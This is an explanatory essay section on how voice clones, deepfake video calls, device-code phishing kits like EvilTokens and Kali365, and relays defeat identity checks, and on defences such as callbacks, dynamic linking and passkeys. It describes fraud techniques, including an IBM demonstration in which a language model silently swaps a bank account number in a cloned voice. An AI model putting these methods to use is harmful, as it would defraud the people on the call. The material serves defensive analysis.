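A credential also wouldn't show that a person is at the keyboard. Nora could let her own AI agent use hers, which Adler and colleagues treat as a possible benefit, and some agents may identify themselves to websites openly. Whether a person is present hardly matters to a site that wants to limit free trials or fake reviews, because each person still counts once. It matters much more where a single success is valuable, such as taking over one bank account. An attacker then needs to borrow only one credential, and the bank can't tell from it whether the human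 involved is Nora.

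## Live calls: challenge questions, familiar voices and calling back

When Nora phones her bank, the verifier is a clerk who hears a voice, asks some questions and decides whether to believe the answers. Help desk workers, colleagues and relatives make the same decision, often while the caller insists that it's urgent. Most of what they can ask the caller for is speech, which is very easy to pass on.

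### Personal questions and code words

A clerk might ask for Nora's date of birth, her first school or her last card payment. These questions only check whether the caller knows a fact, which a criminal may have found in a leaked database. A recent payment is harder to look up in advance, but the question is just as easy to relay to Nora during the call. If an accomplice posing as the bank has her on another line, she may answer without knowing that the question came from the clerk.

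Some help desk frauds apparently didn't need a relay because the staff never set a challenge. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant, its help desk provider. Partial transcripts in the lawsuit allegedly show Cognizant's staff resetting passwords for an intruder without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. In one call, the intruder mentions not having a password, and the agent offers to provide one. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services, which it performed reasonably.

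The 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts is a more famous example, but the evidence is weaker. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *MGM Data Breach Linked to Vishing* quotes a post by vx-underground, a website that collects malware. The post claimed that the attackers found an employee on LinkedIn, called the help desk and got in after "a 10-minute conversation". MGM's public filings don't confirm the call or identify the attackers, according to BTW Media. The post describes an ordinary phone call, so the case isn't evidence that AI voices fool help desks.

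A family or a finance team can agree on a code word instead. A leaked database is unlikely to contain it, and a criminal who has cloned a grandson's voice doesn't know it. To relay the word, the criminal would need the real grandson on another line at the same time, with some reason to say it, which is much harder than finding a recording of his voice.

But a code word usually stays the same, unlike the random numbers in the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Anyone who hears it once can use it in the next call. A worried grandmother might also give it away by asking, "Is the word 'pineapple'?" Changing the word after every use would stop an eavesdropper from reusing it, though few families would keep that up.

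### Recognising a voice

People tend to trust a voice they know. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested this with 604 listeners in two groups in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. The first group heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without knowing that some of the voices were AI-generated. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs with two real clips of one person, 83% of pairs with a real voice and its clone, and 11% of pairs with two similar-sounding people.

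The second group, who knew that some clips were artificial and had to pick them out, recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Listeners will therefore accept most clones if they suspect nothing, and even when suspicious they will miss many clones and mistake about a third of real speakers for fakes.

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, slightly less than the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong think people have become more sceptical of all recorded speech. That could be right, but some of the genuine recordings came from newer collections, so the change in recordings may explain part of the drop.

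Practice doesn't seem to help much. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than fifteen, and the increase may be because better players kept playing. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain activity but didn't make their answers more accurate.

All these experiments used recordings. Bhatti and colleagues note that most such studies use short, neutral clips, without the urgency and claims of authority in a real scam. A live call lasts longer, so the listener has more to judge, but the caller also has time to frighten her.

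### Security strings in a borrowed voice

Some encrypted calling apps ask both people to read out a short authenticated string to detect anyone intercepting the call. This works only if each person can be sure who is reading. In *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2014) tested that assumption with 30 participants, who listened to a voice until they were familiar with it and then judged whether the same person was reading a string.

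Software imitated the victim's voice in two ways, by converting an attacker's voice into the victim's and by rearranging pieces of the victim's recorded speech. The table gives the share of voices that participants accepted as the familiar speaker, counting half of the "maybe" answers as yes.

| String | Genuine speaker | Different person | Converted voice | Rearranged recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
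| Numbers | 57.5% | 14.5% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Unrelated words | 51.7% | 17.7% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Sentences | 50.8% | 21.7% | 51.4% | 81.7% |
| All strings | 55.4% | 18.0% | 50.6% | 78.2% |

Participants accepted the rearranged recordings more often than genuine clips of the speaker. The genuine clips had different background noise from the clips they had learned the voice from, and they probably mistook this for a change of speaker. The test was small, with one or two samples of each attack, and most participants weren't native English speakers, so the exact percentages mean little. But the technology tested is twelve years old, and voice cloning has improved a lot since.

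The one-in-a-million odds for a 20-bit string hold only if the attacker can't say any string he chooses in the other person's voice. If he can, his chance of success is roughly the share of listeners who accept the voice, which was between a half and four-fifths here. Longer strings made the converted voices measurably less accurate, but people would have to read and compare more words on every call.

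Adding video didn't help much. Shirvanian and Saxena replaced the spoken string in a one-minute video so that it no longer matched the speaker's lips, and only two participants noticed.

### One altered detail in a genuine call

In a 2024 demonstration, an IBM researcher put an AI system in the middle of a live conversation between two people. As Lee describes in *Audio-jacking*, the system passed on what they said until one of them gave a bank account number, then substituted a different number in a clone of that person's voice. Lee says three seconds of recorded speech are enough to make such a clone.

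Checking the speakers' identities wouldn't have exposed this, because both were who they claimed to be. Even if they had answered personal questions, given a code word and recognised each other's voices, the account number would still have been wrong. Simple software can forward a call, but changing one detail requires understanding what the speakers mean. Lee found that the language model made this previously hard part very easy.

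The demonstration had limits. The system needed a few extra seconds to make the substitution, which it covered with a phrase about looking up the number, and a poor clone would have stood out from the real voice around it. Lee reports that the speakers didn't notice, but doesn't give the number of trials or an error rate. An attacker would also have to get into the call first, for instance by compromising a phone or calling service. The demonstration shows that the substitution is possible, but isn't evidence that criminals use it.

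Lee advises people to paraphrase and repeat sensitive details. This may catch a clumsy substitution, but Lee reports that when one speaker asked the other to "repeat it", the language model treated "it" as the account number and changed the answer again. Comparing the number with a record from outside the call, such as an old invoice, would be safer.

### The video meeting at Arup

The best-known video-call fraud used less live AI than people often assume. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video meeting with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other staff. He was suspicious at first but sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). Arup confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", as reported in Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant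 Arup £20m*.

The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator, describes the same fraud without naming Arup. Police believe the fraudsters made the meeting video in advance from public videos and recordings of the officer, so nobody on the screen interacted with the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text message.

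If the police are right, the fraudsters didn't relay anything and their fake couldn't have answered a question, so asking the finance chief about last week's budget meeting would probably have exposed it. The police also describe a case from that May, in which a trading company employee spent nearly half an hour in a video meeting with a "boss" made from altered public videos, then sent almost HK$4 million.

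### Whispering, turning and covering the face

A fake made in advance can't respond to an unexpected request, but software can now replace a face or voice during a live call. Researchers have therefore looked for requests that such software handles badly. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine example. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

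In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) asked people on video to do tasks such as turning their heads, covering their faces and sticking out their tongues. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) used tasks for phone calls, such as whispering or speaking through cupped hands. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested two current face-swap tools in live video sessions.

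| Research | Sample | AUC without a request | AUC with requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GOTCHA*, video | 47 people, 56,247 short videos | No comparable figure | 88.6% (human judges), 80.1% (software) |
| *PITCH*, voice | 100 people, 18,600 genuine and 1.6 million fake recordings | 56.0% (software) | 88.7% (software) |
| Firc and colleagues, video | 6 people, 108 live sessions | 87.8% (software) | 98.8% (software) |

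The requests clearly helped, since the detector in *PITCH* did little better than guessing on ordinary speech. On a harder set of recordings, people working alone were right 72.6% of the time. Seeing the software's verdict raised this to 79.4%, and letting the software decide whenever the person was unsure raised it to 84.5%. The software alone was right 87.7% of the time, but the researchers preferred to keep a person in charge of the call.

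Honest callers also fail these tests. The full system that Firc and colleagues built missed 2.8% of attacks (two of 72) and rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions (four of 36). At that rate, a call centre that tested 10,000 genuine callers a day would wrongly reject about 1,100. The study had only six participants, so the true rejection rate could be quite different, but a bank would need a much lower rate than 11.1% before it could test every caller.

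The best requests also change as the fakes improve. Six of nine earlier challenges from *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) were ineffective against the voice converter in *PITCH*. In *GOTCHA*, covering the face with a hand was the most effective type of request, and head movements were near the bottom. Four years later, Firc and colleagues tested two tools and got their best results from head movements against both, along with combined gestures against the first. Against the second, which they had set up to cope with objects in front of the face, covering the face made detection worse than sitting still did. The sample was small, so differences between single gestures are uncertain, but a company that chose its test in 2022 and never changed it could now be relying on one of the weaker ones.

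### A real person passes the test

These challenges test for signs of synthesis. *GOTCHA* explains that such a test, unlike a password or a fingerprint check, assumes no prior knowledge of the person. If the clerk doesn't know what Nora looks like, an impostor can pass by turning his own head.

An attacker can also pass the test by showing the bank's clerk the real Nora. She thinks she is on a video call with her bank, but the attacker is passing her picture on to the clerk. The clerk asks her to look left and touch her nose, and she does. The detector correctly finds no fake, just as the jeweller got valid answers from the diner's card. A better detector wouldn't help, because the picture is real.

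A relay adds some delay. Firc and colleagues found that each request typically took a second longer in attack sessions than in genuine ones. But the times overlapped a lot, with an AUC of only 73.2%, and generating the false face took some of the extra time. Forwarding a genuine picture skips that step, so the delay would probably be smaller and easier to blame on a bad connection.

### Calling back

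All the checks so far test whoever is on the line. In a callback, the clerk hangs up and dials the number the bank already has for Nora, so the clerk no longer has to judge whether the caller sounded like her. A criminal who made the first call isn't on the second unless he also controls Nora's phone or the route to it. If Nora never asked for a transfer, she can tell the clerk.

Nora can do the same when a caller claims to be from her bank, by hanging up and dialling the number on her card. Placing the call herself isn't enough, because ATHR's victims did that too, using a number from the attacker's email.

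Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, recommend callbacks for suspicious payments and estimate that each one adds about three minutes. They say staff should record whom they called, which number they used and what the person said before releasing the money. Their examples of firm rules are a call for any payment over $500,000, plus a second approval if someone changes the recipient's details. They also recommend drills with synthetic voices to test whether staff follow the rules when a senior executive appears to be asking.

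A three-minute callback is a small delay even in a fast fraud. According to Jagtiani and colleagues, some fake executives get a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. If the Arup employee had called the finance chief before each of his 15 transfers, the calls would have taken about 45 minutes, and the first would probably have stopped the fraud. But Jagtiani and colleagues don't measure how many frauds callbacks prevent, so the case for callbacks relies mainly on reasoning about how they work.

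A callback works only if the number on file is still the customer's. If a criminal has got into Nora's account and replaced her phone number, the bank will call the criminal. A bank should be wary of a number that changed shortly before a large request, and could call the old one as well.

The call may also fail to reach Nora's phone if someone has diverted her calls or persuaded her phone company to move her number to another SIM card. Even if the bank dials correctly and reaches her, malware on her phone could put the software from Lee's demonstration in the middle of the callback, where it could change a detail.

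A callback also won't stop a fraudulent payment if the employee who answers is helping the criminals, though it does leave a record of who approved the payment.

An honest person can still approve the wrong thing. If the clerk asks only, "Did you just call us?", Nora may say yes because she called about something else. The clerk should give the amount and the recipient and ask whether she wants the payment to go ahead. This won't help if a criminal has convinced her that she must move her savings to a "safe account", because she'll want to make the transfer. The clerk therefore also needs to ask what it is for.

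Callbacks are awkward for help desks because many people call because they have lost their phone. The help desk could instead call the employee's manager at a number on file, or ask the employee to come to an office. Both are slow, and staff who have to resolve calls quickly will be tempted to skip them. An impostor will naturally claim to have lost the phone, so the checks for lost phones need to be at least as strict as the normal callback.

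### What the police advise

In the same 2024 document, the Hong Kong government relays police advice on deepfakes, which is to ask the other person to turn their head in different directions and watch for anything odd, to test them through the content of the conversation, and to avoid video calls from strangers. Anyone who gets a video or audio recording of a relative or friend asking for money should check by phone. People who are in doubt can call the police's anti-scam helpline.

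Asking questions would have been useful in the two video meetings, because the fraudsters apparently played prepared material. Asking the caller to turn their head still seems a reasonable test, but a person watching for odd details may miss what a detector would catch, and better face-swap software could make the test useless. Calling a known number doesn't depend on how good the fake is. The police advise it only for requests from relatives and friends, although the two most costly frauds in the document involved a supposed finance chief.

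## Approvals on a second device: device codes and payment confirmations

A clerk who calls Nora back can tell her the amount and the recipient and ask whether she wants to make the payment. An app on her phone can show her the same details and let her approve or reject the payment. Services use approvals like this for logins as well as payments, but the protection depends on how much information the request includes. With device-code login, designed for televisions, Nora lets a device into her account, and that device may not be the one in front of her. She approves one amount to one payee when she confirms a payment under the European system.

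### Signing in a television

Typing a password with a remote control is tedious, so a new television may show a short code and a web address instead. Nora opens the address on her phone, types the code, logs in and approves the television. Meanwhile, the television repeatedly checks with the service to see whether she has finished. Once she has, the service sends the television an access token, which lets it use her account. The service often sends a refresh token too, which lets the television get new access tokens later without another approval from her. Printers and meeting-room screens can sign in the same way.

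In device-code phishing, the "television" is the attacker's computer. The attacker gets a code from the service and sends it to Nora with a plausible reason to enter it, such as a claim that she must verify her identity to open a shared document. She enters it on the service's genuine site and passes every check there. The service then sends the tokens to the attacker's computer.

In the relays described so far, the victim's answer passed through the attacker. Here the attacker passes on only the challenge, and Nora answers the service directly. Checking the web address doesn't help, because the address is correct. A passkey wouldn't protect her either, because it doesn't work on fake sites but does work on this one, which is real.

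The service has a record of which device the code belongs to, and Nora knows which screen she is looking at, but nothing compares the two. Lowe's repair to the Needham–Schroeder protocol worked because Nora's computer could make that kind of comparison.

### A warning from 2019

Device-code login is part of OAuth, a family of standards that let an application use someone's account without learning the password. *OAuth 2.0 Device Grant* (Denniss, 2019), also known as RFC 8628, defines this login method. Its security section describes the attack as "remote phishing" and recommends telling users that they are authorising a device, asking them to confirm that they have it with them, and showing them information about it.

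The same section deals with guessing, using the example of an eight-character code drawn from an alphabet of 20. There are 20^8, or about 25.6 billion, possible codes, so a guesser with five attempts has about one chance in 5 billion. As with Nora's six-digit code, a longer code wouldn't stop phishing, because the attacker already has the code.

A short lifetime helps more, since a code sent by email may expire before anyone reads it. But the code must last long enough for an honest user to find a phone and log in. The standard also states that a phisher in contact with the victim in real time can supply a fresh code. Criminals were doing this on a large scale by 2026.

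In August 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued broader advice on logins and approvals that involve two devices. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, explain that the two devices have no technical means of authenticating each other, which leaves only the user's judgment. They list 17 countermeasures and describe the limits of each. These five show the pattern:

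| Countermeasure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Codes expire quickly | Use of old codes sent by email | The attacker can request a code once the victim responds |
| Only trusted devices can start a login | Requests from an arbitrary computer | The attacker may get hold of a trusted device or imitate one |
| Both devices must be close together | Attacks from a distance | Some location checks are easy to deceive |
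| Tokens work only on the device that received them | Selling the tokens to others | The attacker can still use them on that device |
| Users learn about the attack | Some mistaken approvals | A good fake request can look just like a real one |

Kasselman and colleagues recommend a proximity check where possible, but how close the devices must be depends on the case. In one example, a thief copies the QR code from a rental bicycle and sticks it on another bicycle in the same rack. A customer scans the copy and pays, and the thief rides off on the bicycle that unlocks. A location check accurate to the nearest street wouldn't detect the fraud.

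Researchers have also examined such systems with mathematical models. In one analysis that Kasselman and colleagues cite, the attack disappeared only when the model included a "careful user" who could prevent it. This is useful to know, but it leaves the bank or employer needing a careful user every time. Their advice is to avoid device-code login for anything sensitive or valuable and to use it only where the devices can't support something better. (The better option they prefer uses Bluetooth and passkeys.)

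### EvilTokens and Kali365

Criminals and spies used device-code phishing before AI was much involved. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had been targeting governments, charities and companies since August 2024. Microsoft found no flaw in its code that enabled the attacks, and noted that they weren't unique to its products.

Microsoft's device codes last 15 minutes. Attackers used to put the code in the email, so anyone who opened the message 20 minutes later was safe. Newer kits request the code when the victim follows the link. Proofpoint's *Device Code Phishing is an Evolution in Identity Takeover* calls this a "seemingly small change", but it means the email can sit unread for days and still work.

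Device-code phishing spread quickly in 2026. In the first quarter, Microsoft considered it an emerging threat, still smaller than the other kinds of phishing it tracked. Over ten days in April, Proofpoint saw around seven kits that looked nearly identical. The operator of Tycoon 2FA also began selling device-code phishing after the March takedown.

EvilTokens was among the largest of the new services. It started in February 2026 and charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports Microsoft's figures of more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. That is roughly 1,700 inboxes a month until the takedown in September, compared with about 3,100 known victims a month for Tycoon. The two counts may define victims differently, but EvilTokens was clearly a substantial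 operation within months.

Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. British police arrested two alleged operators and released them on bail while the investigation continued. The takedown alone probably won't end device-code phishing, because many other kits offer the same technique and Tycoon's customers had alternatives within months.

Kali365, another subscription service, appeared in April. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned the public about it in May but gave no number of victims. Proofpoint found that ODx, a popular login-relay service, was using Kali365 to provide its own device-code attacks. Adding up the services' victims could therefore count some people twice.

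### What the AI did

AI was involved in almost every part of EvilTokens except the approval. Investigators found that its developers had "vibe coded" much of the platform, meaning they had a language model write the software. An AI assistant helped customers compose emails. In a related campaign, Microsoft saw messages that generative AI had tailored to the victim's job, with subjects such as invoices and manufacturing.

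The more unusual use of AI came after the break-in. According to the Microsoft officials Greig quotes, EvilTokens' AI tools summarised and translated stolen emails, identified who could authorise payments, and suggested whom to impersonate. Work that used to take criminals days or weeks took minutes. This could make each stolen inbox more profitable, even if AI didn't increase the number of people who entered a code.

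Ordinary software was enough to request a code, display it and wait for Nora to approve. Microsoft reported a higher success rate than in earlier device-code attacks but did not give the figure. It attributed the increase to automation and freshly generated codes. The better emails may also have helped, but nobody has published a comparison that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

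Proofpoint also found operators exposing their own usernames, infrastructure and stolen data because they hadn't secured their AI-built control panels. Some campaigns sent blank emails with an attachment, perhaps because part of the process was automated and nobody checked it. Easier development seems to have brought in more criminals, including some unskilled ones.

### Turning device codes off

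Blocking device-code login is an unusually simple defence for employers, because most employees rarely need to sign in on devices such as televisions. Microsoft, Proofpoint and the FBI all recommend blocking it except where the organisation needs it. The FBI advises first checking which equipment depends on it, and exempting emergency accounts so that administrators don't lock themselves out. A company with meeting-room screens could allow it only for the screens' accounts or only from its own network.

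Proofpoint also suggests allowing logins only from registered or approved devices, though an organisation will probably need exceptions here too. It recommends training employees not to enter codes from untrusted sources, since the usual advice to check the web address doesn't help against this attack.

If somebody has already approved an attacker's device, changing the password may not remove it. Microsoft warns that even revoking the account's sessions often leaves existing access tokens working for up to an hour, so it recommends temporarily disabling the account. This inconveniences the employee, but an hour is a long time to leave the account open, since Microsoft saw some attackers register new devices within ten minutes of getting in.

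### What matching a number fixes

Nora's employer may use an app prompt instead of a code. That leaves no code to intercept, but an attacker who has her password can trigger the prompt whenever he likes.

Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an administrator whose phone keeps buzzing at night until he accidentally approves a login while trying to make it stop. Something similar happened at Uber in September 2022. The company said an attacker with a contractor's password kept trying to log in, and the contractor eventually accepted one of the prompts.

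Number matching makes this kind of mistake much harder. If Nora is half asleep and didn't start the login, she has no number to enter. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for login notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker sends prompts to 10,000 people and 1% approve without thinking. With a plain "approve" button, the attacker gets into 100 accounts. If those 100 people instead had to enter a two-digit number and typed one at random, about one of them would get it right. Most would presumably give up rather than guess, so the real number should be even lower.

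The calculation changes if the attacker can give Nora the number, as Tycoon's fake pages and phone scammers can. Matching proves that the person using the phone received the number from the login page, but not that she was looking at that page herself.

Number matching closely resembles device-code login. In both, a person reads a number on the device requesting access and enters it on one she already trusts. Number matching is safer because the attacker normally needs Nora's password before he can trigger a prompt, but she can approve somebody else's session with either method.

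Callers who could exploit this have become more common. Microsoft found that malicious calls over Teams, its workplace chat and calling program, had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. That figure counts attempted calls, a growing share of which went unanswered or ended quickly. It doesn't show how many accounts were stolen or how many callers relayed a number.

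More detail in the prompt can help. Kasselman and colleagues recommend telling the user what is requesting access and why, and making "decline" at least as easy to choose as "approve". A prompt showing that someone is signing in to the payroll system from another country might make Nora stop, but it might reassure her if the caller has already told her that the IT department is testing payroll from abroad. An app can also require her to use a phishing-resistant login on the first device before it sends a prompt, though many people would then wonder why they need the prompt.

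### One amount, one payee

The app can show more useful information when the approval is for a payment. EU Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, requires "dynamic linking" for online payments that need strong authentication. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code must stop working.

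The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but a bank could use something like this:

code = F(K, payment number, amount, payee)

F is a keyed hash, like the one that generates codes in an authenticator app, and K is a secret that Nora's banking app shares with the bank. The payment number makes the code different each time, even if she pays the same bill twice. When the code arrives, the bank calculates its own from the payment it is about to make. If the two codes don't match, the bank refuses the payment.

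Suppose Nora owes her electricity company €50 and an attacker controls the web page on which she enters the payment:

| What happens | What the banking app shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker changes nothing | €50 to the electricity company | Nora approves and the bill is paid |
| Nora approves, then the attacker changes the payment to €5,000 for a stranger | €50 to the electricity company | The code doesn't match and the bank refuses |
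| The attacker asks for €5,000 for a stranger from the start | €5,000 to the stranger | Nora can see the change and decline |
| A caller persuades Nora to send €5,000 to a "safe account" | €5,000 to the "safe account" | Nora approves and the bank accepts |

In the second row, Nora doesn't have to notice anything, because the bank's calculation catches the change. In the third, she has to read the app's screen and trust it over the web page, which may still show €50. If she approves without looking, the code will be valid for the €5,000 transfer.

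Dynamic linking is still much better than an ordinary login code. If Nora typed six digits that weren't tied to a payment, an attacker could use them for any amount. Dynamic linking also limits the damage from a mistaken approval to one payment, while approving a device code may give an attacker access to an account for weeks.

A texted code can also meet the rule if the bank calculates it for one payment and includes the amount and payee in the message. But this protects Nora only if she reads the details before copying the code, and her phone's notification may show the code more prominently than the payee, whereas an app can put the amount in large type above the button. Neither method helps if malware changes what her phone displays, so the regulation also requires banks to protect the details in transit and on the screen.

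Recognising the payee can be difficult even when the display is accurate. Few people know their electricity company's account number, and the company may collect payments under a different name. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a customer enters matches the account before sending a euro transfer. This should expose an account in a stranger's name, though a persuasive caller can explain away a mismatch. (The problem is different again when an AI agent makes a payment and nobody looks at the screen.)

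The rules let banks skip a fresh approval for certain payments, including some of up to €30 and those to payees the customer has already marked as trusted. This makes shopping less tedious, but the customer loses the protection of seeing what the confirmation would have shown.

### When the payer agrees

Much of the remaining fraud looks like the last row of the table. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who calls a customer, pretends to work for the bank, and asks the customer to review suspicious payments. The customer correctly declines several that the attacker has just created. The attacker then says the account isn't safe and the money has to move to a new one, and the customer approves the transfer. Declining the earlier payments may even have made the customer trust the attacker more.

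Persuasion now appears to be a large part of the problem in Europe. In a joint report published in December 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, which are direct payments between accounts. The two authorities attribute this mainly to scams that manipulate the payer.

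The 85% is the share of losses that customers bore, which may differ from the share of fraud that involved persuasion. EU law generally requires banks to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but customers have fewer rights when they approved the payment themselves. Customers would therefore be expected to bear a high share of losses if many had approved the transfers. Some may have lost money for other reasons, such as a bank refusing a refund because it said they had been grossly negligent.

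Dynamic linking still prevents an attacker from changing a payment unnoticed, so the figures don't show that it has failed. But this protection gives fraudsters more reason to manipulate the payer instead. An AI or a person could do the persuading, and the code would be equally valid either way. To stop such payments, a bank has to do more than check the approval, for example by delaying an unusually large transfer to a new payee.

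### Moving away from texted codes

Several regulators have decided that banks rely too much on codes sent by text message. News reports often describe the new rules as bans, but they differ quite a lot:

| Country | What the rules cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Bank logins by customers who have activated a digital token | Major retail banks had three months from July 2024 to phase out one-time codes |
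| United Arab Emirates | Codes sent by text and email for bank transactions | Phase-out began in July 2025, with a deadline of March 2026 |
| India | Authentication of digital payments | In force since April 2026; texted codes are still allowed |

Singapore's digital token is a function of the bank's app that approves logins on the customer's phone. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banking association jointly announced an end to texted codes, but only for customers who already had a token. The Central Bank of the UAE went further by telling banks to replace codes sent by text and email, mainly with approvals in their apps.

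The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, requires at least two forms of proof, and for most digital payments at least one must be unique to the transaction. A fresh code sent by text can still meet this requirement, but banks now have clearer permission to use other methods, such as fingerprints and approvals in an app. The rule is therefore better described as an attempt to reduce dependence on texted codes than as a ban on them.

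Replacing the codes stops some attacks completely. A criminal who takes over Nora's phone number no longer receives anything useful, and she has no code to read out. But if the replacement is a plain "approve" button, an attacker can still start a login and persuade her to press it. Singapore and the UAE will gain more from the change if their banks' apps show exactly what the customer is approving.

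App approvals also make it important to control who can install the app as Nora. Singapore learned this in late 2021, when phishing cost 790 customers of the bank OCBC S$13.7 million. The measures that followed included a delay of at least 12 hours before a new digital token could become active. If a criminal tries to set one up in Nora's name, she has some time to see the bank's warning and call for help. Someone who has just lost a phone has to wait too, which is annoying but probably worth it for an app that can approve payments.

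## Passkeys: a response that works only on the real site

An approval on Nora's phone protects her only if she notices what she is approving. With a passkey, her browser checks for her that the page's address matches the site the key belongs to, and a relay like Tycoon 2FA fails that check. Attackers have therefore looked for ways to avoid the passkey, and some work well.

### A passkey login, step by step

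Passkeys use a standard called WebAuthn, the latest version of which is the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication* (2026). When Nora sets up a passkey at her bank, bank.example, her phone creates two linked keys. The bank gets the public key, which it can use to check signatures. The private key, which is needed to make them, stays on her phone or in her password manager, stored under the name bank.example.

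Later, she opens the bank's login page in her phone's browser:

1. The bank's server sends a random challenge, which is 32 bytes long in W3C's sample code.
2. The page asks the browser for a signature from a key for bank.example.
3. The browser checks that the page really is at bank.example or a subdomain such as login.bank.example. If it isn't, the browser refuses.
4. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the page's full address.
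5. The phone finds the key stored under bank.example, asks Nora for her fingerprint or PIN, and signs.
6. The bank checks the signature and the data it covers.

The signature covers both the site's name and the browser's record:

record = (purpose, challenge, page address)

signature = Sign(private key, H(site name) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ H(record))

H is a hash function, which turns any data into 32 bytes that change completely if the data changes. The purpose distinguishes logging in from creating a new key. The flags show, among other things, whether Nora responded to the prompt, and the counter can help the bank notice if someone has copied the key.

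In step 6, the bank checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address is one of its own, and that the name is correct. It then checks the signature with Nora's public key. If anyone had changed the address after she signed, the hash would be different and the signature wouldn't match.

The full address adds a check that the name alone doesn't provide, because a key for bank.example also works on the bank's subdomains. If an attacker took over a forgotten subdomain, the browser would allow the request, and the bank would have to notice the unexpected address itself. The latest version of WebAuthn also lets a company use one passkey across several related domains (at least five, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*). This is convenient for a bank with a separate site in each country, but the bank has to keep control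 of every domain on its list.

### What a look-alike page gets

Suppose Nora follows a link to bank-secure.example, which hosts a perfect copy of her bank's page. The attacker's server can fetch a fresh challenge from the real bank and pass it to her browser, since the challenge isn't secret. The attacker will have more difficulty getting a signature that the bank will accept.

| What the attacker tries | What happens |
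|---|---|
| Ask for Nora's key for bank.example | The browser refuses because the page is at another address |
| Ask for a key for bank-secure.example | The phone has no such key |
| Persuade Nora to create a passkey for the fake site first | The phone signs, but the bank doesn't know that key and the signature covers the fake address |
| Change the address in the browser's record | The signature no longer matches |

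In the first two rows, the relay fails before any signature exists. Proofpoint's *Don't Phish-let Me Down* reports the same result with real phishing kits in 2025. Most of them showed an error when they reached an account protected by this kind of login.

As in Lowe's repair to the Needham–Schroeder protocol, software compares the names. The browser uses the address it has connected to, regardless of the logo on the page or what Nora believes about the page.

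A persuasive AI can therefore convince Nora that the fake page is genuine and still get nothing from the passkey. She has never seen the private key, and her screen shows no number she could read out. Speed doesn't help the relay either. W3C's sample code allows five minutes for a login, but even a relay that delivers the challenge in a millisecond is refused.

An attacker can't realistically guess a valid response either. NIST requires cryptography strong enough that breaking it would take about 2^112 attempts, or 5 × 10^33. At a trillion attempts a second, that would take around 160 trillion years. A flaw in the browser, the signature method or the bank's checks could give attackers another way in, and AI may help them find one, but exploiting it would take more than relaying messages.

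Another, rarer way around the address check is to obtain a fraudulent certificate for bank.example and divert Nora's internet traffic. The attacker might then show her a fake page at the correct address. NIST therefore considers binding to the connection more secure than binding to the site's name, though it accepts both. Earlier versions of WebAuthn had an optional field for identifying the connection, but W3C no longer expects anyone to use it.

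### What "phishing-resistant" means

NIST defines phishing resistance as a login protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". The definition applies whether Nora reached the impostor through an email, a search result or a phone call.

One-time codes don't qualify, whether they come by text or from an app, because Nora enters them by hand. NIST gives a relay as its example of what can go wrong. Printed recovery codes don't qualify either, for the same reason.

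The definition covers only fake verifiers, so it is narrower than the term suggests. A passkey can meet it and still not stop device-code phishing, which uses the genuine site.

### Signing in with a phone nearby

Nora may want to log in on a hotel computer while her passkey is on her phone. She scans a QR code on the computer's screen with her phone. The two devices then set up an encrypted connection over the internet, and the phone sends its signature to the computer.

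The address check alone can't protect this arrangement. Suppose an attacker opens the bank's real site on his own computer and sends Nora a picture of the QR code. His browser would record the correct address. If nothing else were required, Nora's phone would sign him in.

The phone therefore also sends a short Bluetooth signal containing information that the computer needs to complete the connection. A computer in another city can't receive the signal, so the attempt fails. This tests whether the computer asking for access is near the person approving it, which device-code login doesn't do.

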